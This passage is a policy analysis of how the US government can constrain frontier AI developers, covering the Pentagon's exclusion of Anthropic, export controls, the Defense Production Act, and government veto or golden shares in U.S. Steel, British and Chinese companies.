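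Lin had examined the same kind of evidence and found it weak. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the disputed use. These incidents show that a model can fail a government user at a bad moment, but they are poor evidence that Anthropic would make it fail on purpose.

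Under the majority's reading of section 4713, Anthropic's purpose did not matter. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Henderson, dissenting, read the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

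The words "any person" support the majority, since section 3252 uses "adversary" instead. But every developer controls how its model behaves by training it, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover the whole industry. The main limit on which developers the Pentagon could exclude would then be the requirement that it find the exclusion necessary, and the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon a good deal of deference on that finding.

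On the constitutional claims, the D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice after the decision was enough, and that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The refusal convincingly explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Michael's memorandum dwelt on the company's dealings with the press, or why Trump's order, which was not before the court, covered the housing finance agency.

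On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in the petition that the panel gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also objects that it received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations, which are normally entitled to notice before a designation. In August, the same court faulted the Pentagon for labeling the sensor maker Hesai a Chinese military company without proper notice. That ruling strengthens Anthropic's argument about notice.

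Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The section 4713 exclusion stands in the meantime.

### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

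The best argument for the Pentagon is that the military has to know its tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed a brief supporting the government.

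Such uncertainty justifies refusing to buy Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could do so. The harder question is whether it also justifies requiring contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. The government argued that ordinary purchasing decisions would not remove Claude from products that other companies supply. Lin pointed out that Michael never raised this concern in his memorandum and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has formally barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor could argue that Claude is one. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to want a stronger tool, though it could also have written a ban on Claude into the contracts for its most sensitive systems.

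Neither argument supports a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. A company that builds aircraft for the Air Force does not endanger those aircraft by using Claude to answer customers' emails in its civilian business. Stopping it would only deprive Anthropic of a customer, so Lin treated the ban as a use of the government's power to punish rather than its freedom to choose suppliers.

### How much money was at stake

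Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times that annual average. Most of the pressure therefore came from what the government could make other customers do. Anthropic made the estimate itself and had reason to stress the harm, but the government offered no evidence against it.

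Some of the damage began before any court acted. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Law firms advised defense contractors to reconsider their relationship with the company. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. The District Court for the Northern District of California also cited trade associations whose members had lost contracts and had to rebuild products that contained Claude.

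Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's order, so the effect of a full year's ban is unknown. The government argued that Anthropic could not have suffered much, citing reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. But the Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 remained in force throughout those months, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could withstand losing its military business as long as its other customers stayed.

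The government also needed Anthropic. In April the company announced it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work, and it gave several agencies access. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court at the time.

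Investors still had to consider the dispute when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the prospectus also lists the Pentagon as a risk.

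### What purchasing can obtain

Government buying power works best on a developer that wants the business and has no strong objection to the terms. The Pentagon could get "any lawful use" terms from such companies without a court order or a new law. It has even more leverage over a company that depends on it. A small firm that earned 80% of its revenue from military contracts could hardly have refused as Anthropic did.

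Anthropic could refuse because most of its business was elsewhere and it valued the two restrictions more than the contract. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The threat of exclusion therefore failed to change the terms, and carrying it out reduced the Pentagon's access to Claude. After February 27, the Pentagon had less left to threaten, and its main remaining inducement was an offer to lift the ban.

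Exclusion could also make the military a less attractive customer. CCIA argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision creates risk for commercial technology companies that want to work with the national security agencies. A developer that fears the same treatment might give in, or it might choose not to sell to the Pentagon at all so that it has no military contracts to lose.

A developer that accepts every term of a government contract still controls the rest of its business. An "any lawful use" clause lets the military use a model however it likes within the law, but it does not let officials delay the model's public release, stop the developer from training a more dangerous one or block a merger with a competitor. The government could demand these powers as a condition of a contract, but a developer that found them unacceptable could turn the contract down and carry on without it.

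## What a veto share would add to these powers

A developer that turns down a government contract still decides for itself which models to train and release. A veto share could end that freedom for every decision the share covers. Veto shares are hard to compare with existing powers in American practice, though, because the government used one of those powers to obtain its best-known veto share. It got the share in U.S. Steel through a CFIUS review, and CFIUS gets its authority from section 721 of the DPA.

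### How the DPA produced the U.S. Steel share

Section 721 applies mainly to deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. CFIUS, which the treasury secretary chairs, reviews these deals and can impose conditions to reduce any national security risk they create. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the committee must first determine that the conditions resolve its concerns, taking into account whether officials can monitor and enforce them.

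The committee can also refer a deal to the president, who may prohibit it after finding credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security. The president must also find that no other law except IEEPA provides adequate power to deal with the threat. Courts cannot review the prohibition or these findings.

The companies notified CFIUS of the U.S. Steel deal in March 2024, and the committee referred it to President Biden that December. Biden prohibited it on January 3, 2025, and in April President Trump ordered a new review. Trump's June 13 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (Federal Register, 2025), affirmed both of Biden's findings but added that conditions could adequately reduce the threat. It kept the ban but made an exception if the companies signed a national security agreement and continued to comply with it, so a breach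 could bring the ban back.

The government's veto share in U.S. Steel came from formal findings about Nippon Steel's purchase of the company in 2025. But if U.S. Steel asks to move its headquarters in 2040, the government can refuse without finding that the move would endanger anyone.

The vetoes mostly concern the company's investment, location, acquisitions and plants, and some of the protections expire on set dates. According to S&P Global, Nippon Steel may not close or sell the Granite City works in Illinois before June 2027, or any other U.S. Steel plant before June 2035. The agreement also bars the company from selling steel on the spot market far below the average price, which shows that a negotiated list can include terms far removed from military security.

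David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier case of a company issuing stock to the government, but he thought the effect was not very different from what CFIUS often does. In past agreements, the committee had required companies to keep operations in the United States, accept a government-approved director, and guarantee supplies to federal agencies. Harrell (2025) explains in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* that the government used to put such terms in contracts, and that nothing in section 721 appears to prevent it from also asking for a share.

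A veto share differs from a contract mainly in what happens when a company disobeys. If a company breaks a contract with CFIUS, the government has to seek a penalty, an injunction or a new review. With a veto share, the company's own charter requires the government's consent, so its directors generally lack the authority to act without it, and banks and business partners have reason to check that the government has agreed.

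### Why this route does not suit most AI developers

CFIUS has nothing to review when an American developer sells its shares mostly to Americans. But Section 721 also covers some foreign minority investments in companies that make critical technologies or hold sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to secret technical information or a say in certain decisions. If a foreign state's investment fund wanted a seat on a developer's board, CFIUS could examine the deal and attach conditions to it.

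Those conditions would have to address a risk that the investment created. Officials could reasonably demand that the fund have no access to the model weights. They would struggle to explain why the fund's board seat required a government veto over releases to American customers, since a dangerous model would be just as dangerous without the fund's money. The developer could also drop the investor. Nippon Steel could have abandoned its deal, but it wanted to buy the whole company and had no other way to do so. An AI developer with plenty of willing investors would give up much less by refusing the government's conditions.

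### Other ways to obtain a share

The simplest alternative is for the government to ask a developer for a share and the developer to agree. Many corporate charters let directors create preferred stock (a separate class of shares with its own rights) without a shareholder vote. At other companies, shareholders would have to amend the charter.

The government also needs legal authority to accept the share. Harrell found that almost no statute expressly lets agencies take stakes in companies, but several are broad enough for government lawyers to interpret them as allowing it. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars an agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorizes it. A single veto share would probably not break that rule, because the developer would still run its own business. That argument gets weaker as the veto covers more decisions.

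In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, Press (2026) writes that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes in key suppliers and that its likely justifications fail. The government needs an appropriation to buy stock, but it might avoid that difficulty with a veto share if it could get one without paying. A veto share would be more vulnerable to a challenge under the major questions doctrine, though, because a lasting say over how a leading AI company is run is harder to describe as an ordinary detail of a contract. Harrell expects few legal challenges while companies consent, which is a problem because it affects how visible the power would be.

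The government could instead require a share in exchange for funding. It acquired 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 with funds from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. In return, it paid Intel sooner and released the company from many of its obligations under earlier grants. The Pentagon appears to have relied on Title III of the DPA for its stake in MP Materials. Title III lets the president buy industrial resources and support new production capacity.

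This works when the company needs the money. Harrell recalls that the Biden administration did not demand equity from chipmakers partly because most would have turned down the subsidies and kept manufacturing in Asia. Frontier developers raise enormous sums privately, so they would rarely accept a permanent veto in exchange for a federal grant. A company in Anthropic's position would not accept one for a military contract either, since Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business over two usage restrictions.

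A developer might concede more to get a permission than to win a contract. In June 2026, Anthropic could not offer Fable to the public until Commerce withdrew its directive, and officials could in principle have asked for a veto share in exchange for withdrawing it. That would have been legally risky, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license, and a developer could argue that a valuable share was such a fee. The argument would be harder to make about a share with no dividends or resale value. Harrell expects someone to sue eventually if officials regularly demand shares in return for contracts or licenses.

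Congress could settle the question of authority with an AI statute that authorizes veto shares, specifies which decisions they cover, and requires an agency to make findings before it refuses consent. In 2018 Congress expressly allowed the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, to take minority stakes. A company forced to issue a veto share might claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it.

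But a Congress willing to write such a law would have little need for the share. It could give an agency the power to block a dangerous release at every developer, as Amodei has proposed, and let companies challenge the agency's decisions in court. A share is most useful to an administration that wants more control than current law provides but cannot get a bill through Congress.

### Money and control in the 2026 proposals

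The proposals of 2026 were mostly about sharing the profits from AI. In early June, Chen (2026) reported in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that the administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI but had not settled the details. The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner", but he did not explain whether the public would have a vote.

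NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes OpenAI's own, more specific plan, in which leading American AI companies would each put 5% of their equity into a government fund. The fund would resemble the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American.

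The reported offer was financial. A 5% shareholder cannot block a decision that the other shareholders support, and the reports mention no special rights. Even a larger stake does not necessarily bring control, as the government took one in Intel without a seat on the board. To gain a say over releases, the government would have to negotiate a veto in addition to the stock.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted both money and control. Under the bill he released on June 18, any AI company with yearly sales above $200 million would pay a single tax in stock, according to Roll Call (2026). The public would own half of each company. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, says a commission of seven members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would exercise all the voting rights and choose directors. Sanders says in the Congressional Record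 that voting shares and equal representation on each board would let the government "block decisions that hurt the public".

With exactly half the votes, the commission could stop any proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one alone. Its power would resemble a veto share that isn't limited to a list of decisions, since it would cover whatever came before the shareholders or the board. The stake would also give the commission a financial reason to approve profitable releases. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that public ownership is a poor way to steer companies, noting that Norway's sovereign wealth fund does not seem to have moved oil companies toward greener policies. The essay recommends taxing companies for revenue and pursuing control separately. A veto share with no economic value would at least avoid the conflict of interest,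 because the government would earn nothing from the releases it allowed.

None of these plans appears to have produced a stake in a frontier developer by early December. The OpenAI plan would probably need an act of Congress. Roll Call judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and a congressional report in August warned that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends on January 3, 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

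The government has kept buying into other industries. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts stakes in 40 companies and describes them as bids for control with no exit plan. In the financial rescues of 2008 and 2009, by contrast, the government meant to sell its holdings once the crisis had passed. An AI developer that agreed to a government stake now could not safely assume it would be temporary.

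### Six decisions at one developer

The table takes a hypothetical American developer with no foreign buyer, no federal grants and a modest amount of military business. It shows which existing powers would apply to six of the developer's decisions, and whether a typical veto share would too. "Typical" here means a share like the one in U.S. Steel or the older European ones, whose lists of vetoable decisions mostly concern ownership, location and major assets.

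| Decision | Existing power | How securely it applies | Typical veto share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model at home | Export controls, indirectly; DPA allocation, in theory | Weakly | Only if the list includes releases |
| Starting a large training run | DPA section 705, for information only | Well for notice, hardly at all for a block | Only if the list includes training |
| Selling the company to a foreign buyer | CFIUS | Very well | Yes |
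| Moving the company abroad | Export controls on its technology; CFIUS in some cases | Partly | Yes |
| Replacing the chief executive | Security clearance rules, for classified work | Hardly at all | Usually no |
| Refusing a military use | DPA Title I; purchasing | Well or poorly, depending on the demand | No |

Export controls can stop a release at home only by accident, as they did with Fable, and a developer could avoid this by checking its users' citizenship. The allocation power does not depend on foreign users, but officials would have to stretch a law about scarce supplies to cover a product they consider dangerous. A veto share would work much better if the list of decisions the government could veto included model releases. The U.S. Steel list does not cover the sale of new products, so negotiators would have to add model releases to the list for an AI developer.

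A training run is even harder to stop. The government can use Section 705 to make a developer describe its plans, but not to make it abandon them. Commerce could try to allocate the necessary computing power to other uses, but that would require a convincing defense need for the computing power. As with releases, a veto share would help only if the parties included training in the list of decisions subject to veto and defined it precisely. A limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, for example, would miss a developer that made a much stronger model with less computing power, or that split its work into several smaller runs.

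The power to block the sale of the company to a foreign buyer through CFIUS is among the most secure the American government has. It is permanent, it covers completed deals, and courts cannot review the president's findings. Biden's ban on the U.S. Steel purchase shows that a president will use it even against a buyer from an allied country. A veto over foreign sales would duplicate this power, so a veto share would add something only if it also covered sales to American buyers, which CFIUS cannot review.

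Suppose next that the developer wants to move its legal home to Ireland and keep the same, mostly American, shareholders. CFIUS might have no foreign buyer to examine. Commerce's strongest use of export controls on AI would be to require a license before the company gave its weights to foreign staff, but that would not stop the company from changing its registration or tax residence. U.S. Steel and Royal Mail both need their governments' consent for such a move, so a typical veto share would let the government block it.

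The government has almost no formal power over the choice of a chief executive. A company that does classified work generally needs a senior manager with a security clearance. If officials denied a candidate clearance, the company could still appoint that person, but it might have to give up the classified work. Most veto shares would not add a power over the appointment. The U.S. Steel share lets the government appoint one director, who can argue against a candidate but can be outvoted. The parties could add a veto over the choice of chief executive, but it would only let the government reject candidates, not install its own.

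A veto share helps the government least with the last decision, a developer's refusal of a military use. It does not apply there, because a company needs nobody's consent to decline to do something. The government's existing powers do apply. Title I is a secure basis for ordering faster access to an existing service, a contested one for ordering the removal of usage restrictions, and a weak one for ordering a model to be retrained. The Pentagon can also stop buying from the developer or exclude it as a supplier.

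A partial exception would arise if the veto covered changes to the developer's usage policy, because the government could then block new restrictions. A developer that had accepted "any lawful use" terms might be unable to bring back a ban on mass surveillance, while a developer that already had the ban could keep it. The veto's effect would therefore depend heavily on the policy in force when the company issued the share.

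### What the government would gain

A veto share would add the most power over decisions that involve neither a foreigner nor a government purchase. These include releases, training, and mergers between American developers. The government could veto such a merger on safety grounds without having to show that it would harm competition. This veto has a precedent, since the U.S. Steel share already covers material purchases of competing American businesses.

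A veto share would also let officials act without justifying each decision. Hegseth had to give written reasons for excluding Anthropic, so a federal judge could review them, and found them inadequate. The U.S. Steel charter requires no comparable statement. Negotiators could write standards into an AI developer's share, for instance by allowing a veto only if government testers had found a specified danger. But the government would have little reason to offer such a limit if it had the stronger bargaining position.

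The share would also outlast most of the DPA. Legislators can narrow Title I each time it comes up for renewal, as H.R. 7688 would, but a share with no end date would never come up for renewal. Section 721 partly addresses this for shares obtained through CFIUS, because it requires officials to review CFIUS conditions periodically and end those that a threat no longer justifies. However, officials conduct that review themselves, and it would not cover a share that a developer granted outside CFIUS.

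The government would also learn of a decision before it took effect. Commerce sent its letter about Fable three days after the model's release, when many businesses had already built it into their software. If Anthropic had needed consent to release the model, it would have had to approach the government before June 9. Officials could then have tested the safeguards without cutting off existing customers or having to present a safety problem as an export issue. This is the best practical argument for a veto share, though a statute requiring notice before release would have the same advantage.

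The Fable case also shows how easily early notice can fail. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak after the release. Unless government testers had found it first, the government would probably have consented to the release, and a veto limited to releases would have been no use on June 12. To take a model off the market, the government would need a separate veto over its continued sale, which would be close to a shutdown order.

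### What a veto would leave out of reach

A veto share would not let the government order a developer to produce anything. If the military urgently needed computing power during a war, the government would still have to buy it or place a rated order. If the government wanted a model that would plan cyberattacks, it could try to coerce the developer into building one by blocking all its other releases until it agreed. But the developer might prefer to sell its existing models and wait, and its engineers could leave.

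A veto share in one company would also leave the others unrestrained. Suppose four of five leading developers granted the government a veto over releases. The fifth could release a model while the others waited for consent, and could attract their customers and staff. Each company would therefore have a reason to hold out, or to sign only if all the others did. Foreign developers would be outside the arrangement. Export controls have the same weakness against foreign models, as Anthropic's tests of the Chinese model Kimi showed, but a single regulation can bind every American company at once.

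The share's effectiveness would also depend on what the developer told the government. A company could train a powerful system and describe it as an internal tool, or call a major new model an update to an old one. A list limited to "releases" might not cover giving a model to a few large customers. Officials would also need reporting requirements, technical staff and definitions that kept up with the technology, which the share alone would not provide. Section 705 could provide the reporting, as long as Congress kept it in force.

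### Whether a government with screening powers still wants shares

Britain has both veto shares and other powers over companies, so it offers a test of the claim that existing powers make a veto share redundant. The government's special share in the arms manufacturer BAE Systems prevents the company from changing certain rules in its constitution without the government's consent. Under those rules, no foreign investor may control more than 15% of the votes, and most of the directors, including the chief executive, must be British. The government has a similar share in Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for British nuclear submarines.

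Parliament then passed the National Security and Investment Act in 2021. The act, which took effect in January 2022, lets ministers review an acquisition, attach conditions to it or block it on national security grounds. The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that it covers investors who can pass or block a company's resolutions and also those who can "materially influence" its policy. It also covers some asset deals, including those that only give someone a right to use the asset. Unlike section 721, the act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Buyers must notify the government of certain deals in some sectors, including AI.

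The act can therefore reach much of an AI developer's business. In 2022, ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, even though the deal would not have changed who owned the university. They might also review a license that gave a foreign company the weights of a British model.

The redundancy argument holds for takeovers, because the act does much of what the special shares do. If a foreign company tried to buy BAE, ministers could block the purchase even without a special share. The share is slightly simpler, because its 15% limit applies without a review, but the result would probably be the same.

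If BAE replaced a British chief executive with a French one, ministers could not review the change under the act unless it was part of a larger deal, because an appointment alone is not an acquisition. They would have to rely on the share, contract terms or their influence as BAE's most important domestic customer.

Britain kept both special shares after the act took effect. This is weak evidence that ministers consider them necessary, because an existing share is almost no burden to hold and giving one up could look careless. Benjamin Werner found that governments surrender shares more readily when they have other protection, but he studied states under pressure from a European court, and Britain has left the European Union.

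Royal Mail is better evidence, because there the government asked for a new share. When a Czech billionaire's company bought the postal service, ministers could examine the purchase under the 2021 screening act, but they still negotiated a share to keep Royal Mail's headquarters and tax residence in Britain. The act was poorly suited to that purpose, because a change of tax residence is usually not an acquisition and may have little to do with national security.

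For an American AI developer, the British experience suggests that the value of a veto share depends almost entirely on which decisions it covers. A share that covered only foreign takeovers would add very little to CFIUS. A share that kept the company's legal home in the United States would fill a fairly small gap. Vetoes over releases and training would add the most, but the British shares offer no precedent for them, because the shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce do not give the government a veto over each new product. A government with such vetoes would have to decide whether to act far more often than one that could veto only takeovers.

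## Whether a standing veto makes intervention more routine

Besides giving officials more decisions to make, a veto over releases or training runs would make each refusal easier. The Fable directive brought a lawsuit and questions from Congress, and the Pentagon had to defend its exclusion of Anthropic in two courts. The holder of a veto share only has to withhold a signature. If officials use a power more often when it is easier to use, a veto share should lead to more intervention than emergency powers do.

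A standing veto might increase intervention without leading to more refusals. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people adjust their conduct to what they expect someone powerful to do. Baker made much the same point about unused authority under the DPA. A company that expects a refusal will drop or change its plan, and the easier it is for the government to refuse, the more reason the company has to expect a refusal.

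### A worked example

In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled this kind of bargaining, in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept it or keep things as they are. Charles Cameron and others later applied the model to presidential vetoes, and *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews the results.

Suppose a developer and a government disagree about how widely to release a new model, on a scale from 0 (nobody outside the company can use it) to 100 (everyone can). In this invented example, the present policy is 0, the government prefers 20, perhaps access for a few vetted organizations, and the company prefers 100. The company proposes a number, and the government can accept or block it. If the government blocks it, the policy stays at 0.

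The present policy is 20 points away from what the government wants. If blocking involves no legal risk or political effort, the government will accept any proposal up to 40, which is 20 points away on the other side, so the company proposes 40. Now suppose that blocking involves legal risk and political effort equivalent to a loss of 50 points for the government. A block would leave it with a total loss of 20 + 50 = 70 points, so it accepts anything up to 90, and the company proposes 90. In general, the company gets 40 plus the points the government would lose to legal risk and political effort, up to a maximum of 100.

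| Cost of blocking | What the company proposes | Does the government block it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | No |
| 10 | 50 | No |
| 50 | 90 | No |
| 60 or more | 100 | No |

Making the veto free moves the outcome from 90 to 40, even though the government never blocks anything in either case. Someone who counted vetoes might therefore conclude that the free veto had made no difference. Cameron and McCarty draw the same lesson from the basic model, in which blocking is always free: one cannot tell from the number of vetoes how much power a veto gives.

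The example assumes that the company knows exactly what the government wants and how much the government would lose by blocking. It also assumes that only the company can make a proposal. If the government could make a counteroffer, it could demand 20, and the company would accept because it still prefers 20 to 0. A government that trades its consent for concessions is in roughly this position, so the example may understate what a veto is worth.

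### What uncertainty changes

Real governments do veto proposals, and the usual explanation is that the proposer misjudged what they would accept. Suppose vetoing carries no penalty for the government, but the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the government is stricter than it looks and prefers 10. A strict government would accept nothing above 20. The company can propose 20 and be sure of getting it, or propose 40 and succeed 70% of the time, for an average of 28. Because 28 is more than 20, it proposes 40, and 30% of the time the government blocks the release.

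If the government loses 50 by blocking, a strict government accepts anything up to 70 and a lenient one anything up to 90. The company proposes 70, which is certain to be accepted, because proposing 90 would bring an average of only 63, so no veto occurs. If the government loses nothing by blocking, there are more vetoes in this example as well as more caution, because the company has less to lose by gambling. But if the chance that the government is strict is 10%, the company gambles either way, and the risk of a veto is the same.

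Uncertainty also gives officials a reason to refuse proposals they find acceptable. Cameron and McCarty show that a president may veto an acceptable bill in order to look tougher and get a better one next time. A government that expected to review a developer's models for years would have the same incentive to veto the first few releases. It could also bluff. In the model, a veto threat can win concessions even from a proposer who knows that some threats are bluffs.

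Over the past 30 years, American presidents have routinely threatened to veto bills unless Congress changed them, while actual vetoes have fallen sharply, according to *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*. A presidential veto is public, and Congress can override it. A veto share has neither drawback for its holder, so threats to use it should work at least as well.

### The Granite City plant

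The Trump administration first relied on the veto share in U.S. Steel three months after the share was created. In early September 2025 the company said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, but promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay. On September 19 it said it would instead keep supplying slabs to the plant "indefinitely".

The White House then said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had conveyed to the company (Associated Press, *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing*, 2025). U.S. Steel declined to discuss that account and said only that it had found a solution. The government got its way without a formal veto. In terms of the worked example, the company seems to have misjudged what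 the government would accept and corrected itself after a warning.

The plant's history gives some reason to think that the share mattered. Before the government had a share, U.S. Steel idled one of Granite City's blast furnaces in 2019, during Trump's first term, and the other in 2023. But this is only one plant, and other things had changed by 2025. Nippon Steel had just made commitments to the government about U.S. Steel's plants, local politicians were pressing it to keep Granite City running, and the United Steelworkers union accused it of trying to "wiggle out" of its promises.

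It is also unclear how long the company would have kept to its original plan. In December 2025 it decided to restart one of the furnaces, citing customer demand and ordinary business planning (U. S. Steel, 2025). By the end of March 2026 the furnace was producing steel and the company had hired about 400 people to support it (U. S. Steel, 2026). If demand was recovering, the government may have prevented a temporary closure that the company would soon have regretted. But a company that needs to please a veto holder has reason to describe its decisions as ordinary business, so its explanation is not conclusive.

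A year later, the share was affecting negotiations in which the government took no part. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law report, describes the union's contract talks with U.S. Steel. Alvin Velazquez, a labor law professor, said the share gave the union some job protections that it would normally have to bargain for. Other observers thought the company might be less willing to raise wages, because it could not easily change its investment plans if business worsened. They also expected effects at Cleveland-Cliffs, a competitor in which the government has no such share, because the union tends to seek similar terms from both companies. These are experts' expectations rather than measured results, but they are what Friedrich's rule would predict.

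The share also puts pressure on its holder to use it. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that it put Trump in a difficult position. A president who can stop a plant from closing with a phone call can no longer just blame the company if it closes. He has to explain why he did not stop it, and will hear from every mayor and union that wants him to. The same would happen with AI. If a government could veto a model's release and the model then helped someone carry out a cyberattack, voters would ask why officials had allowed the release.

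### Britain's special shares

Britain has a much longer record, and for most of it the government seems to have made little use of its special shares. It had issued 51 of them in privatizations by November 1998, when 20 remained, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. In February 2000 a Treasury minister listed 25 companies in which the government held a special share. He knew of only three occasions in the previous year when ministers had used their powers, though he said there might have been others, according to Hansard (2000). In all three, a company had asked for consent to a restructuring and received it. The Independent reported that at one point the shares had gone unused for so long that Treasury officials struggled to remember how many they held.

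The worked example shows why a count of refusals can mislead, so this evidence that easy-to-use vetoes don't become routine may be weaker than it looks. In two British cases, ministers gained a lot from shares that they hardly had to use.

In 1988 the oil company BP bought most of the shares in Britoil, a Scottish oil producer in which the government held a special share. Chancellor Nigel Lawson could have used that share to remove Britoil's entire board. Instead, he told Parliament that the government did not intend to use its rights as long as BP kept its promises (Hansard, 1988). BP had promised to spend between £300 million and £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, up from about £200 million for the two companies in 1988. It had also promised to run its British, Norwegian and Irish oil fields from Glasgow, move at least 50 senior staff to Scotland, and let the government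 help choose Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors. Lawson credited the share with securing these assurances.

The opposition thought BP had outmanoeuvred Lawson. John Smith, Labour's economic spokesman, called the deal a "pathetic exercise in window dressing", since the share was supposed to keep Britoil independent and BP now owned the company. Another member pointed out that BP and Britoil had spent more on exploration in 1985 than BP was promising for 1990. Lawson answered that the oil price had collapsed in between. BP might have made some of the investments anyway, so nobody can say exactly how much the government gained from the share. But the government had used the share, which it created to stop unwelcome takeovers, to bargain over staffing, research and investment.

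In 1996 the British government used a special share to stop a deal. On April 16 the American utility Southern Company said it was considering a transaction with National Power, one of Britain's two big electricity generators. The government's share capped any investor's holding at 15%, and ministers were reportedly considering lifting the cap in return for changes to the industry. But on May 2 Ian Lang, the trade secretary, announced that he would keep the share because the electricity market was not yet fully competitive. That ended the deal, according to Southern Company's *Release issued regarding National Power* (1996). The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators* put the expected bid at more than £8 billion and reported that analysts could not understand Lang's reasoning. The newspaper also reported that Lang had refused to meet Southern's executives.

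This case allows an unusually direct comparison of the time and work needed to intervene with and without a special share. A week earlier, Lang had used ordinary merger law to block National Power's own bid for a regional electricity company, after the competition authority had investigated the bid for months. With the special share, he stopped a larger deal 16 days after Southern announced its interest, without an investigation, by leaving an existing limit in place.

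British ministers could use their special shares with little effort, but they rarely did, probably mainly because the powers were narrow. Most of the shares only limited how much of a company one investor could own and gave ministers no way to interfere in its daily business, as a minister explained in Hansard (1996). Takeovers and restructurings do not happen often. By contrast, the U.S. government's share in U.S. Steel covers decisions about plants, jobs and investment, and its first known use came within three months.

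### China's 1 percent shares

China is a harder test, because its government could already control internet companies without owning any part of them. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The following April they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power.

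State-backed investors nevertheless took stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of several internet companies. The social media company Weibo told its American investors that a state-backed investor had paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of a Weibo subsidiary, the right to appoint one of its three directors, and a veto over certain decisions about content and future financing. In 2021 a similar investor took 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and also received one of three board seats. Stakes in Alibaba and Tencent businesses followed.

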